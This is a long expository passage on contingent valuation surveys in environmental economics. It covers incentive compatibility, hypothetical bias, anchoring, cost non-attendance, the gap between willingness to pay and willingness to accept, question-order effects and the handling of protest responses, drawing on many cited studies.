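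Half the participants in the experiment made real donations to the conservation group WWF, with one of their two amounts chosen at random as the one they had to pay. When the protected area grew from 20% to 50%, their average gift rose by 57% in the video group and 73% in the virtual reality group, so people responded to scope even when they had to pay. But participants who did not have to pay stated amounts around five times as large for both programs. Their stated amounts also rose with the protected area, so a scope test would not have revealed a problem with their answers.

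## Do people answer truthfully when no purchase can check them?

The gap between stated and real payments in Chung's experiment illustrates most people's first worry about surveys, that respondents will promise more than they would give because they don't have to pay. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias. Samuelson worried instead that people would understate their interest in a public good. In 2007, Carson and Groves argued that the incentive to exaggerate, understate or tell the truth depends on the question, and that one kind of question makes the truth a person's best answer.

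### Why a vote can reward the truth

Suppose an interviewer asks the woman in Ohio to vote on the seabird program at a compulsory tax of *t*. Her answer cannot change the tax. It can only change the chance that the program goes ahead. Let *p*₁ be that chance if she says yes and *p*₀ the chance if she says no, whatever everyone else answers. On average, saying yes instead of no gains her

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)(WTP − *t*).

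If a yes makes the program more likely, the first bracket is positive, so she gains from saying yes exactly when her WTP exceeds the tax. Strictly, the second bracket should be the change in her well-being, *v*(*q*₁, *y* − *t*) − *v*(*q*₀, *y*). The conclusion is the same, because by the definition of WTP that change is positive when *t* is below her WTP and negative when it is above.

This answers both worries. A respondent would gain from understating her value if doing so lowered her share of the bill, but a false no can save her the tax only by losing birds she values more than the tax. If she falsely says yes, she may have to pay for birds she values less than the tax. Economists call a question incentive compatible when answering truthfully is in the respondent's best interest.

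Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, give a short proof of this kind and list the conditions it needs. Carson adds one about later offers. Together they come to this:

- The respondent votes yes or no on a single program at a stated cost.
- The government can make her pay if the program goes ahead.
- Her answer does not affect what the government will offer her later.
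- She cares about the outcome and believes that a yes makes the program more likely.

The vote need not be binding, as long as the government is more likely to act when more people are in favor. Carson, Groves and Mark Machina, in a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), point out that Norway's referendum on joining the European Union was only advisory. Under the same condition, a survey of a sample can replace a vote of the whole public. They call a survey question consequential if the respondent thinks the answers may influence a decision she cares about. If she thinks they can't, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and no answer benefits her more than another, so the theory doesn't predict how she will answer. She may still tell the truth for other reasons.

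The proof removes the selfish reason to lie, but it gives her little reason to be careful. Suppose the tax is $40 and her answer changes the program's chances by one in a million. If her WTP is $60, telling the truth is worth an average of $0.00002 to her. If her WTP is only $10, a false yes costs her an average of $0.00003. Even a hundredth of a cent's worth of satisfaction from declaring support for seabirds would outweigh that. The proof therefore doesn't rule out Diamond's suspicion that people use surveys to express themselves, which also applies to real elections.

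### How other questions break the result

How people vote on a proposal can depend on what they expect to be offered if it fails. In many parts of the United States, if voters reject a school budget, the board can propose only a smaller one. Someone who prefers the proposed budget to none may still vote no, hoping for a smaller one that she likes better. Similarly, in a survey about a national park in the Mojave Desert, stated values changed with what people heard about the chance of a different plan if this one failed.

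Donation pledges fail to show what people truly value because nobody can enforce them. Suppose the seabirds' survival is worth $5 to the woman in Ohio, and a charity asks whether she would give $40 to a fund for them. Saying yes makes the charity more likely to start the fund, and she can later give nothing and let others save the birds. She would then have pledged far more than the birds are worth to her and given less. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, question why anyone would treat the gap between pledges and gifts as the survey's error. Their objection applies to Chung's five-to-one ratio because the real payments in that experiment were gifts to WWF, so some of the gap may come from people giving less than the forest is worth to them.

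Surveys about new consumer products have a similar problem. A shopper who might want a product one day has reason to tell the company that she would buy it, because that helps get it onto the shelves and commits her to nothing. Carson, Groves and Machina argue that new private goods are among the hardest cases for surveys. Many economists had assumed instead that if surveys fail for familiar consumer goods, they must do worse for public ones.

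Respondents who get a follow-up bid learn that the same program is available at two prices. A person who agreed to $40 and would pay $100 may refuse $80 in the hope of getting the program for $40. A person who refused $40 may also refuse $20 because the price seems to be falling, even though she would have accepted $20 as a first offer. Both reactions lower the estimate, as the second votes did in Alaska's survey.

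An open-ended question asks for the most a person would pay for a program, so she has to guess what it will cost her and how the government will use her answer. If she expects it to cost her more than it is worth to her, her best answer is usually zero, even if she cares about what the program would protect. If she expects it to cost less, her best answer depends on how she thinks the answers will be used. She should name a huge sum if she thinks the government adds them up and her own tax is fixed, but something closer to the expected cost if she thinks people who state high values will pay more. This may explain why open-ended surveys get many zeros and usually produce lower values than votes do. More generally, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no format that allows more than two answers can make the truth everyone's best answer, unless we rule out some of the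 preferences people might have.

McFadden treated differences between question formats as evidence against the surveys, but Carson, Groves and Machina argue that such differences show respondents take the questions seriously, provided they go in the direction that the incentives predict. Their argument is reasonable for follow-up bids and pledges, where that direction is fairly clear. Their account of open-ended questions is harder to test, because it can fit almost any answer from zero upward, depending on what we assume the respondent believes.

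Many researchers now use choice experiments, in which each person makes a series of choices between programs that differ in size, features and cost. Vossler and colleagues prove that a series of yes-or-no votes can still reward truthful answers if at most one program will go ahead and each vote affects only the program it is about. Respondents in an ordinary survey may well not believe that these conditions hold. When a question has three or more options, a person may also abandon her favorite for a program with a better chance of winning, as supporters of minor parties sometimes do in elections. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, note that single votes could supply the same information if researchers had enough groups of respondents. Choice experiments are popular largely because they collect more information from each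 person and so cost less.

### When the payment is real

The most direct test compares what some people say they would pay with what others actually pay. James Murphy and colleagues pooled 83 such comparisons in a 2005 meta-analysis. The median ratio of stated to real values was 1.35, so the typical overstatement was about a third, although it was much larger in some studies.

Carson and Groves dismiss most of this evidence. In the typical experiment, the group that doesn't have to pay knows its answers can't affect anything, so the experiment compares a question that has consequences with one that has none. They call such tests "completely useless" for judging surveys that do have consequences. They are right in theory, but their argument supports a real survey only if respondents think someone in government will consider their answers.

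The theory also predicts that people will vote the same way whether the chance that their vote will count is 20% or 80%, because that chance changes the size of the expected gain from voting yes but not whether it is positive or negative. Only a chance of zero could make a difference. But in a 1998 experiment by Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor, groups voted on whether to pay for booklets warning poor people in New Mexico about toxic hazards, and their willingness to pay fell as the chance that the vote would bind them rose from zero to one. Carson, Groves and Machina suggest that people saw the less binding votes as preparation for a fundraising drive, and that in the binding ones they hoped some other group would pay. Both explanations are possible, but the three offered them after seeing the result.

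Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, designed tests to distinguish people who always answer truthfully from those who do so only when they have an incentive. The results of their field experiment, in which people voted on providing a public good, agreed with their theory.

Vossler and colleagues ran a test that was closer to an ordinary survey. In 2009, 220 people in Quebec City each voted on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, along streams or roads, at costs of C$10 to C$75. Trees on other people's farms can have non-use value, so this test is more relevant to the seabirds than one with consumer goods. In three of the four groups, a proposal could go ahead, and everyone in the session would then have to pay. Three plantings went ahead. The fourth group paid nothing and was told only that a government agency would receive the results.

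For a typical planting, the estimated mean value was C$45.05 in the paying group with the clearest rules and 32% higher, at C$59.63, in the non-paying group. After voting, 25 of the 55 people in the non-paying group said they expected public authorities to take little or no account of their choices. The values of the remaining 30 did not differ significantly from those of any paying group. Only one of the 55 said that thinking about other people's votes had changed an answer, which gives little support to Samuelson's fear.

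The result is encouraging, but with 30 people, a moderate gap could easily go undetected. Nobody assigned the beliefs at random, so the people who expected to have influence may have differed from the rest in other ways. In Quebec, people who thought the results would count were willing to pay less than those who did not. In some other surveys they were willing to pay more, possibly because people who like a program are also more hopeful that the government will adopt it. However, the Quebec researchers never told the unpaid group how a future policy would collect its money, and they think a compulsory payment might have brought the unpaid values closer to the real ones.

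### Comparisons with ballots and with behavior

Some surveys ask about measures that later go to a real vote. Carson, Groves and Machina cite a small number of these cases, including one on protecting open space in Corvallis, Oregon, and report that the surveys came quite close to the results. Opinion polls shortly before referendums also predict them well. Polls taken months earlier do worse because opinion changes, not because people answer dishonestly. Supporters usually campaign first, and approval falls once opponents reply. The Alaska survey asked about escort ships that nobody was campaigning against, so it may have measured opinion at its most favorable, although the interviewers did read out reasons for voting no.

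These comparisons show that people treat a survey much like a ballot, which supports Carson against people who think survey answers are random or dishonest. The similarity is weaker evidence against Hausman and Diamond because it doesn't show that either surveys or ballots measure what people would give up. Both may record self-expression or, as Sagoff would say, the judgments of citizens.

Values inferred from behavior don't depend on truthful answers, because people actually paid for a trip or a house. A 1996 review by Carson and three colleagues collected 616 comparisons of survey values with values inferred from behavior. The mean ratio of survey to behavioral values was 0.89, so the surveys gave slightly lower values on average. This is evidence against the idea that people always exaggerate when they don't have to pay.

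But all 616 comparisons concern goods that people use, such as fishing sites and cleaner air around their homes, so applying the result to a remote species is an inference. The inference is reasonable if the main danger is dishonesty, because someone who answers honestly about a fishing site will probably do the same about a remote species, but it is much less secure if, as Diamond and Hausman argue, the main danger is that people have not worked out what the species is worth to them.

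### Remedies

The best-known remedy is a script called cheap talk. Before the vote, the interviewer explains that people often say yes in surveys to things they would not pay for, and asks the respondent to answer as if the payment were real. Carson and Groves object that if the question already gives people a reason to answer truthfully, the script has nothing to correct. Hearing that others say yes and then don't pay may also make a respondent suspect that the program is worse than it sounds, or that people will find ways to avoid the tax. Tests of the scripts have given inconsistent results, and researchers tend to count any fall in the stated value as a success.

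Carson and Groves object less to a milder script that only asks people to think about their budget and whether they could really pay. It may make people answer more carefully, but it draws their attention only to the cost and not the benefits, so it will tend to produce lower values.

Another remedy is to ask people who vote yes how sure they are, and count only the confident ones. For a product people can buy, researchers can set the cutoff at the level of certainty where stated and real purchases agree. They can't do this for the survival of a species, so they have to borrow a cutoff from some other good and hope it fits.

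Consequentiality scripts are meant to strengthen respondents' belief that the survey matters, as was the Department of Commerce's letter before the Deepwater Horizon interviews. Carson and Groves think respondents to most real surveys need little persuading, because it is implausible that anyone would pay for a survey and then ignore it. But nearly half of the unpaid group in the Quebec study expected to have little or no influence, even though they knew a government agency would see the results. A script is also honest only if the government intends to use the answers.

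In 2017, Robert Johnston and colleagues published broader guidance intended to replace the NOAA panel's advice, covering choice experiments as well as single votes. They recommend that surveys describe the present situation, the proposed change and how it would come about in a way that respondents understand and believe, and that researchers test the questionnaire on people before using it. The payment should be credible and binding on everyone. Researchers should consider incentives when they choose a question format, and ask follow-up questions to find out what respondents believed. The guidance also separates practices supported by good evidence from those that are still uncertain. It relies less than the NOAA panel's advice on one prescribed design and more on evidence that respondents accepted the question as the researchers meant it.

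### Respondents who ignore the cost

All of this assumes that people compare the program with its cost. A respondent who ignores the tax will vote yes if she likes the program at all, even if she has good incentives to answer truthfully. This matters most at the highest costs. If a third of the 28% who voted yes at $435 in the Deepwater Horizon survey had ignored the tax and would really have paid nothing, the lower-bound mean would fall by about $41, from $153 to $112.

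Several chapters of McFadden and Train's BP-funded book examine such insensitivity. One compares a single payment with payments that continue every year. A person who would pay $100 once should offer much less than $100 a year forever, but respondents hardly distinguished between the two. Taken literally, their answers implied they cared very little about any payment after the first. Another chapter compared versions of an endangered species survey that differed only in their costs, and found that people shown higher costs appeared willing to pay more. Whitehead suspects cherry-picking, because the chapter used only four of the survey's 44 versions and split them into high-cost and low-cost halves, although the survey's designers had meant the versions to work together.

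But he takes the general problem seriously and has found it in his own data. In a survey about a seabird sanctuary, he included some costs that he thought might be too high. Support should have kept falling as the cost rose, but it stopped falling in the upper third of the range. He estimated a 36% probability that a respondent was ignoring the cost, and adjusting for this halved the estimate of willingness to pay.

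Researchers identify people who ignore the cost either by asking them which features they ignored or by inferring it from their choices. The second approach fits a statistical model with two or more groups, including one whose choices are unaffected by cost, and estimates how many people belong to each. Ignoring the cost inflates estimated values because choice experiments calculate willingness to pay for a feature by dividing its effect on choices by the effect of cost. If 30% of people ignore the cost but not the feature, the average effect of cost shrinks to roughly 70% of what it is among the others, and a true value of $60 would appear as about $86.

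The figure of 30% for respondents who ignore the cost is realistic. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, cite a review of 32 articles in which that was the average, with a range from zero to 78%. Another review, of 20 environmental studies, put the share between 60% and 90%. Estimates this far apart suggest that the result depends heavily on the survey and the statistical model.

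Hindsley and colleagues also re-analyzed two older surveys with a simple model in which one group ignores everything, including the cost:

| Survey | Share ignoring everything | Change in willingness to pay after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring Sarasota Bay, Florida, paid for by a one-time tax | 24% | 15% to 20% lower |
| Charter fishing trips in the South Atlantic | 45% | Mostly 14% to 27% higher for larger catch limits, but 26% lower for king mackerel |

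The correction therefore does not always lower values, and it can also change how much they vary with scope. In a 2025 study that Hindsley and colleagues describe, Whitehead and two co-authors estimated that 25% of respondents ignored the cost and 42% ignored the size of the program, including 11% who ignored both. When they corrected for this, values fell for small programs and rose for large ones. Some surveys may thus fail scope tests because a minority of respondents ignored the numbers, even though the rest responded to them.

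These models detect votes that do not change with the cost, and inattention is only one reason for that. Some people may value the birds at more than the highest tax on the list, and would rationally say yes to every amount. Others may refuse on principle to weigh a species against money, as Spash and Vatn describe. Carson, Groves and Machina suggest that people who find a stated cost implausible may replace it with the one they expect, so a yes at $435 might really be a yes at $100. Whitehead's 50% cut is right for people who did not notice the tax, but it would wrongly discard the value of anyone who noticed it and would have paid.

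Follow-up questions could help separate these groups, but few researchers look for the problem. Hindsley and colleagues found 70 choice experiments published in six leading environmental economics journals from 2021 to 2025. Three-quarters never mentioned that respondents might have ignored part of the question, and only two made this a main part of their analysis.

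## Does the preference exist before the question is asked?

A respondent who reads every word and answers honestly may still have no figure to report. When an interviewer asks the woman in Ohio what the seabirds are worth to her, she might retrieve a value she already holds, as she would her phone number. She might discover one by starting from a vague concern and working out how much she would pay. Or she might make one up on the spot from cues in the question, which psychologists call constructing a preference.

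These accounts predict different results when researchers vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the questions. If people retrieve a value they already hold, their answers should stay the same. If they discover it, their answers may vary at first, but people who start from different figures should converge after some thought and practice. If they construct it, practice may make their answers firmer without making them converge, because each person settles near the figure they started from.

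### Dollars as a rating scale

*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) argues that people mostly have attitudes to public issues, meaning feelings of varying strength for or against something, and that a dollar answer is one more way of expressing them. In a study it draws on, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged some of 37 problems, such as pollution that threatens peregrine falcons. Each visitor used one of four measures: willingness to pay, political support, importance, or the satisfaction expected from contributing. The average answers ranked the problems in much the same order whichever measure was used. Rank correlations between the dollar answers and the other measures ran from 0.76 to 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order.

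This agreement is consistent with economic preferences, since someone who cares more about falcons than about some other problem should both rate them as more important and offer more money for them. The dollar amounts are harder to defend, because differences between the problems accounted for only 4% of the variation in them, compared with 8% to 16% for the ratings. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people assign any numbers they like to the loudness of tones. People roughly agree that one tone is twice as loud as another, but one person calls them 10 and 20 while another calls them 100 and 200. The larger numbers don't mean that the second person hears the tones as ten times louder. But a survey that averages dollar amounts gives more influence to people who use bigger numbers.

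Jurors show the same pattern. When 899 adults judged cases of people injured by defective products, differences between the cases explained 49% of the variation in how severely they wanted to punish the company, but only 6% of the variation in the damages they would award. Consumer theory cannot explain this pattern because the participants weren't buying anything.

It is still unclear how much of the variation in people's offers is arbitrary. If large offers reflect stronger concern or a bigger budget, they should correlate with environmental involvement or income. Kahneman and colleagues report that these correlations are usually low or absent. In the Alaska survey, however, people with higher incomes were willing to pay more. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the data to separate meaningful differences from arbitrary ones.

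Even the ranking of two problems can change when people compare them directly. Visitors who rated one problem before hearing about the other gave damage to coral reefs an average importance of 3.78 out of 6 and an increase in a blood cancer among the elderly 3.24. When a problem came second and people had to consider both, the reefs scored 3.62 and the cancer 4.26. The amounts people offered conflicted with their choices in a similar way. Across seven pairs of problems, only 41% of the people who stated different amounts offered more for the health problem than for the ecological one, but 66% of responses favored the health problem when people had to choose.

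Kahneman and colleagues conclude that there is "no stable preference order to be measured". That seems too strong for this example. The comparison may have reminded people of their existing belief that human health comes before reefs, which they had no reason to think of when they saw the reefs alone. They would then be discovering what their priorities imply. Kahneman and colleagues themselves recommend having people choose in a broad context, because such choices are more likely to be stable and rational.

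### Anchors

An anchor is a number that pulls later answers toward it. In a 1998 experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people first said whether they would pay a given amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills, and then stated the most they would pay. The average maximum was about $20 when the anchor was $5, and about $143 when it was $400.

Yes-or-no questions produce higher values than open-ended ones. Carson and Groves attribute the difference to incentives, but the same experiment suggests anchoring as another explanation. People also answered factual questions, such as whether the tallest redwood in California was above a certain height, and had no reason to misstate their answers. The average implied by the yes-or-no answers was about three times the average of the open-ended answers for factual questions, and about four times for willingness to pay. A method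 with fewer assumptions put both ratios at a little over two. Incentives may still contribute, but anchoring alone can produce a large gap.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether an anchor could shape a whole set of answers. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then what the most they would pay was. Real purchases depended on the answers. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a simpler accessory, a cordless trackball. The students seemed to know which product was better, but not how much either was worth to them.

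In another experiment, students bid for the chance to earn money by listening to an unpleasant noise, which they had already heard. Before the auction, they considered whether they would listen again for either 10 cents or a dollar. Their average bids were as follows:

| Length of noise | After a 10-cent anchor | After a $1 anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | $0.24 | $0.47 |
| 30 seconds | $0.38 | $1.32 |
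| 60 seconds | $0.67 | $2.11 |

Both groups wanted more money for a longer noise, so either group's answers would pass a scope test. Someone who saw only one group's answers could easily mistake them for evidence of a settled value. Passing a scope test therefore shows that people adjust their price sensibly as the quantity changes, but the price they start from may still be arbitrary.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the social security result. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tested students in Los Angeles using random numbers and similar products. The correlations between anchor and stated value ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 for selling prices and were all close to zero for buying prices, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring with lotteries. Yoon,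 Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, also describe earlier results for preferences as inconsistent, unlike the robust effects in classic anchoring tasks.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the anchor is a random number or people have incentives to answer well. These limits only partly protect surveys, because the tax in a survey doesn't look random and respondents can reasonably take it as a clue to the program's cost or quality. An answer based on that clue is less arbitrary than one that follows a social security number, but it still isn't a value the person held beforehand.

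### Why people ask for more than they would pay

In the early 1970s, economists asked duck hunters what minimum sum they would accept to give up a season's hunting, and how much more they would have paid before giving it up. The averages were $1,044 and $247. Many economists blamed the survey for the gap, because theory seemed to imply that willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) should be close.

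Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that theory allows a large gap when a good has few substitutes. Suppose a person has $100, *x* is what she spends on everything else, and *q* is the number of seabird colonies, which a program would raise from one to two. In each row below she would pay $50 for the second colony:

| Well-being | How well money replaces a colony | WTP | WTA |
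| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x* + 50*q* | Perfectly | $50 | $50 |
| *xq* | Partly | $50 | $100 |
| −1/*x* − 0.02/*q* | Poorly | $50 | No sum is enough |

In the last row, even unlimited money would only make her as well off as having the second colony would, so no finite payment can compensate her for going without it. Since all three people have fixed preferences, a gap between the two measures does not prove that people invented their answers.

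The explanation works less well for small sums. If the person in the last row had $50,000 and would pay $40 for the second colony (which requires replacing 0.02 with a much smaller number), her WTA would be only about six cents higher. For her WTA to be two or three times what she would pay at that scale, other goods would have to be almost useless as substitutes, which is conceivable for a species but not for a coffee mug.

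Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, can explain gaps of this kind even for small sums. In a 1984 experiment with real money, Jack Knetsch and J. A. Sinden gave half the participants the chance to pay $2 to stay in a raffle, and half of that group paid. They gave the other participants free tickets and offered to buy the tickets back for $2. If owning a ticket made no difference, about half of this second group should have refused to sell, but 76% refused.

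Experiments on substitutes support both explanations. Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the two measures converged for candy bars and mugs, which have close substitutes. For a reduced health risk, the gap persisted even when people took part in the market repeatedly. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) reports that having a substitute available narrowed the gap but did not close it.

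For a 2002 review, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell collected 201 ratios of willingness to accept to willingness to pay. The mean was 7.17 and the median 2.60. The ratios did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical choices, which rules out the simple explanation that the gap exists because nobody has to pay. Loss aversion is also compatible with a stable preference, though one that depends on what the person thinks she already has. To predict whether the woman in Ohio will ask for $100 or offer $40, an analyst has to know whether she regards the birds' survival as something she already has.

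### The order of the questions

Carson argues that standard theory allows a program to be worth more when it comes early in a sequence. Suppose a person's well-being is ln *x* + *n* ln 2, where *n* is the number of colonies saved and *x* is the money she has left from an income of $100. She would pay $50 for one colony and then, with $50 left, $25 for another. Whichever colony comes second is worth less to her only because she has less money by then.

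The income effect almost disappears at realistic prices. A person with the same kind of preferences and $50,000 who would pay $40 to save the first colony would pay about $39.97 to save the second. A large drop would therefore have to come from substitution, meaning that saving one colony makes her care less about saving another. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that substitution can explain most of the drops that surveys find, since it would imply that cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes satisfies the public's demand for clean lakes.

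Researchers can remove both effects by presenting the programs as alternatives, so that nobody has received or paid for an earlier one. Order should then make no difference. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* (Poe, 2016) describes such a test, in which 70 students at the University of East Anglia valued three possible improvements to a campus lake. They valued the smallest improvement significantly more when it came first than when it followed the larger ones. The results for the largest improvement were less clear.

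Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen found a similar effect in 2008 with real purchases. People offered C$2.40 on average for a pack of orange juice when it came first, and C$1.67 when it came after larger bundles that included it. Income, substitution, and unfamiliarity with orange juice cannot explain this.

### Do the same anomalies in markets rescue surveys?

Poe takes up Carson's point that shoppers violate the simple theory too, and argues that economists should compare surveys with actual behavior. Besides the orange juice, he cites an experiment on donations for wind power, in which the average real gift was $86 when people could only accept or refuse a stated amount and $36 when they picked from a list. Lades, Zawojska and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalies or Expected Behaviors?*, match many more survey anomalies with similar behavior outside surveys. For example, shoppers partly ignore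 taxes added after the listed price, much as some respondents ignore a program's cost.

These parallels answer critics who reject surveys for faults they tolerate in market data, but they don't show that a survey has measured a stable value. If an early question changes both what people offer for a lake and what they pay for juice, then both figures depend partly on that question. Ariely and colleagues draw this conclusion about markets, and doubt that ordinary purchases reliably reveal what would make people better off. Shoppers can at least learn by buying juice again, but Diamond and Hausman argue that people get no such practice in valuing the survival of a species.

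### Practice and discussion

If people discover their preferences, experience should weaken the influence of anchors. Ariely and colleagues tested this by having people price the unpleasant noise nine times, and the prices of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups did not converge. In the auctions, bids within each group moved closer together, but toward a figure that depended on the group's anchor. Agreement among people who have influenced one another is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right value.

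A further experiment gave people three anchors in turn, each with a different noise. Some saw 10, 50 and 90 cents, and others saw the same amounts in reverse. At the third noise, people who had started at 90 cents had just seen the 10-cent anchor, but they still asked for about 63 cents to listen, compared with 45 cents for those who had started at 10. Their decisions had also become more sensitive to price. At the start, 55% would listen for 10 cents and 73% for 90 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. By the end, the figures were 41% and 82%. People had developed a firmer sense of their price during the experiment, and the first anchor still influenced it.

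Ian Bateman and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2008 with a survey designed to give people practice. Respondents answered a series of two-step yes-or-no questions, and the anchoring in their early answers faded with repetition. The researchers rejected both the idea that people arrive with well-formed values and the idea that they stay tied to an arbitrary starting point. The results fit the view that people discover their preferences through practice, although respondents may partly have been learning how the questions worked.

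Group-based valuation gives people time to think as well as practice. In a 2002 study of wild goose conservation in Scotland, Douglas Macmillan and colleagues held two meetings a week apart, so that participants could ask questions, discuss the program and talk it over at home. On average, participants offered to pay much less than people in ordinary interviews. The lower average may reflect more careful thought, but it doesn't show that people came closer to a value they held all along.

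Whether discussion clarifies a preference or creates a new one depends on what changes people's minds. If the woman in Ohio lowers her offer because she learns that the seabirds also nest on another island, she is applying the same concern to better information. If she lowers it because a confident neighbor says $10 is plenty, the neighbor may have supplied the figure. Someone who comes to see protecting the birds as a shared duty may have changed what she cares about, and she might still endorse the change. Researchers could learn more by giving separate groups the same facts but different starting prices and discussion leaders. If the groups reached similar values, that would suggest they had discovered a preference they already held, though it would not prove that the final value existed before anyone asked.

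Even a value that people reach through good deliberation may not describe the public, because most people have not deliberated. An agency that uses such a value is estimating what people would think after discussion, and should say so.

The evidence for settled rankings is better than the evidence for settled dollar amounts. In the noise experiments, the anchor changed how much people asked to be paid but not where they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus. Kahneman and colleagues suggest a scale of standard cases like the one the NOAA panel proposed for oil spills. Respondents would then not have to name dollar amounts, the task they do worst, but somebody would still have to choose them. The choice of standard cases would matter too, since a damaged reef may look less important next to a cancer than next to another reef.

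## What refusals and protest answers mean

Suppose the woman in Ohio votes against a $40 tax to save the seabirds, and then against a $5 tax too. She may not care about the birds, or she may think that the shipping company whose vessel brought the rats should pay, that the government would waste the money, or that it is wrong to put a price on a species. She would cast the same two votes for any of these reasons. Economists call an answer a protest response if the person is objecting to the question or the way of paying, rather than reporting a value of zero.

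Researchers usually look for protests by asking people why they refused to pay. People choose a reason from a list or give one in their own words. Answers such as "I can't afford it" and "other things matter more to me" usually count as true zeros, while "it is unfair to ask me to pay" usually counts as a protest.

Puri, Levers and Pradhananga (2026), in *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems*, asked Minnesota residents to vote on a yearly rise in property tax or rent to control zebra mussels and other invaders of the state's lakes. Of 213 people, 54% voted for it, 22% were unsure, 8% voted no for ordinary reasons and 16% voted no in protest. Two-thirds of the no votes were therefore protests. The 35 protesters gave these reasons:

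| Reason | Share of protesters |
| --- | --- |
| Would oppose any rise in property tax | 54% |
| Distrust of the government or the program | 17% |
| Other people, or everyone, should pay | 11% |
| Would pay for individual lakes but not for the whole state | 11% |
| The money should come from another source | 6% |

*Why rational agents report zero or negative WTPs* (2021) argues that opposing any tax rise can be rational given everything a person already pays in tax, even if it can sound like a refusal to think about the question. For example, someone who thinks her taxes are too high may want the state to protect its lakes with money from another program. If the survey offers only a tax rise, she will honestly vote no, and her vote will reveal little about what the lakes are worth to her.

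### What the analyst's choice does

Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey. Of these, 200 protest, and the other 800 would pay an average of $50. If the protesters' average value is *V*, the mean for everyone is

0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × *V*.

| Treatment of the 200 protesters | Value of *V* this implies | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as zero | $0 | $40 |
| Drop them | $50 | $50 |
| Assume they care more than the others | $100 | $60 |

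An analyst who drops the protesters and then multiplies the remaining average of $50 by the number of households in the country is assuming that protesters value the good as much as everyone else, on average. If the program costs $45 per household, it passes a cost-benefit test when protesters are dropped and fails when they are counted as zeros. It should pass if the protesters' actual average value, *V*, is at least $25, but nobody knows whether it is.

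The share of yes votes depends just as much on how protesters are counted. If 440 of the 800 people who did not protest vote yes at a given cost, support is 55% when the 200 protesters are excluded and 44% when their refusals are counted as no votes.

How analysts should treat protest answers depends on what the survey is for. *Market Models, Protest Bids, and Outliers in Contingent Valuation* (1994) points out that analysts have to decide whether a survey represents a private market or a political one, and whether to drop protests. These decisions are connected. Someone who opposes every new tax will vote no in a real referendum, so a forecast of the result should include her. A claim for damage to birds requires an estimate of what the birds are worth to her, which her vote does not reveal.

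Some researchers count protest answers as refusals to pay, and others drop them. Puri and colleagues counted protests as no votes, which gave a deliberately cautious estimate of $35 to $40 per household per year. *Valuing an urban marathon as a public sport service*, a study of the Seoul marathon, dropped 180 protesters from a sample of 1,250 and kept 241 people as true zeros. Including the 180 as zeros would have lowered a simple average by 14%. *Estimating the economic value of ultrafine particles information* (2021) had 38 protesters, about 4% of its sample, and reported the result both with and without them.

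Dropping protesters can also change who is left in the sample. In *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases*, a survey in several European countries, protesters were older, poorer and less educated than other respondents. *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies* (Rankin and Robinson, 2018) describes statistical corrections. Some estimate how likely each kind of person is to protest and adjust the results, and others fill in plausible values for the protesters. These methods are better than ignoring the problem, but researchers cannot check the results because they never observe how protesters would have answered if they hadn't protested.

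### "Exxon should pay"

In the Alaska survey, 17.9% of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the escort ships. Carson and colleagues counted only people who said this before the interviewer asked why they had voted no, so others may have felt the same way. The team had expected the complaint and gave interviewers a scripted reply that the oil companies, including Exxon, would pay part of the cost.

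The team's statistical model compared these people with others who had similar incomes, attitudes to the environment and beliefs about the program. The estimated effect of the complaint was −1.226 on a logarithmic scale, which means that people who made it would pay about 29% as much as similar people who did not. Removing the effect for 17.9% of the sample multiplies the median by

e^(0.179 × 1.226) ≈ 1.25,

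which raises it from $30 to $37. The extra $7 comes to more than $600 million across the country. Correcting at the same time for people who pictured the wrong damage or doubted the ships brings the median to $48.

The adjustment assumes that the complaint caused the low values. Some people may have been unwilling to pay anyway and blamed Exxon as a respectable way to say so. The model cannot separate these people from those who would have paid if Exxon had not been at fault.

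In *Protest responses and willingness to pay*, a study of stormwater pollution, Jorgensen and Syme (2000) suggest that a person's attitude toward paying for a public good may influence her answer independently of other factors. They oppose dropping protesters from the sample. If they are right about this attitude, it probably also affects people who say yes, so removing only those who refuse leaves a sample unusually comfortable with paying.

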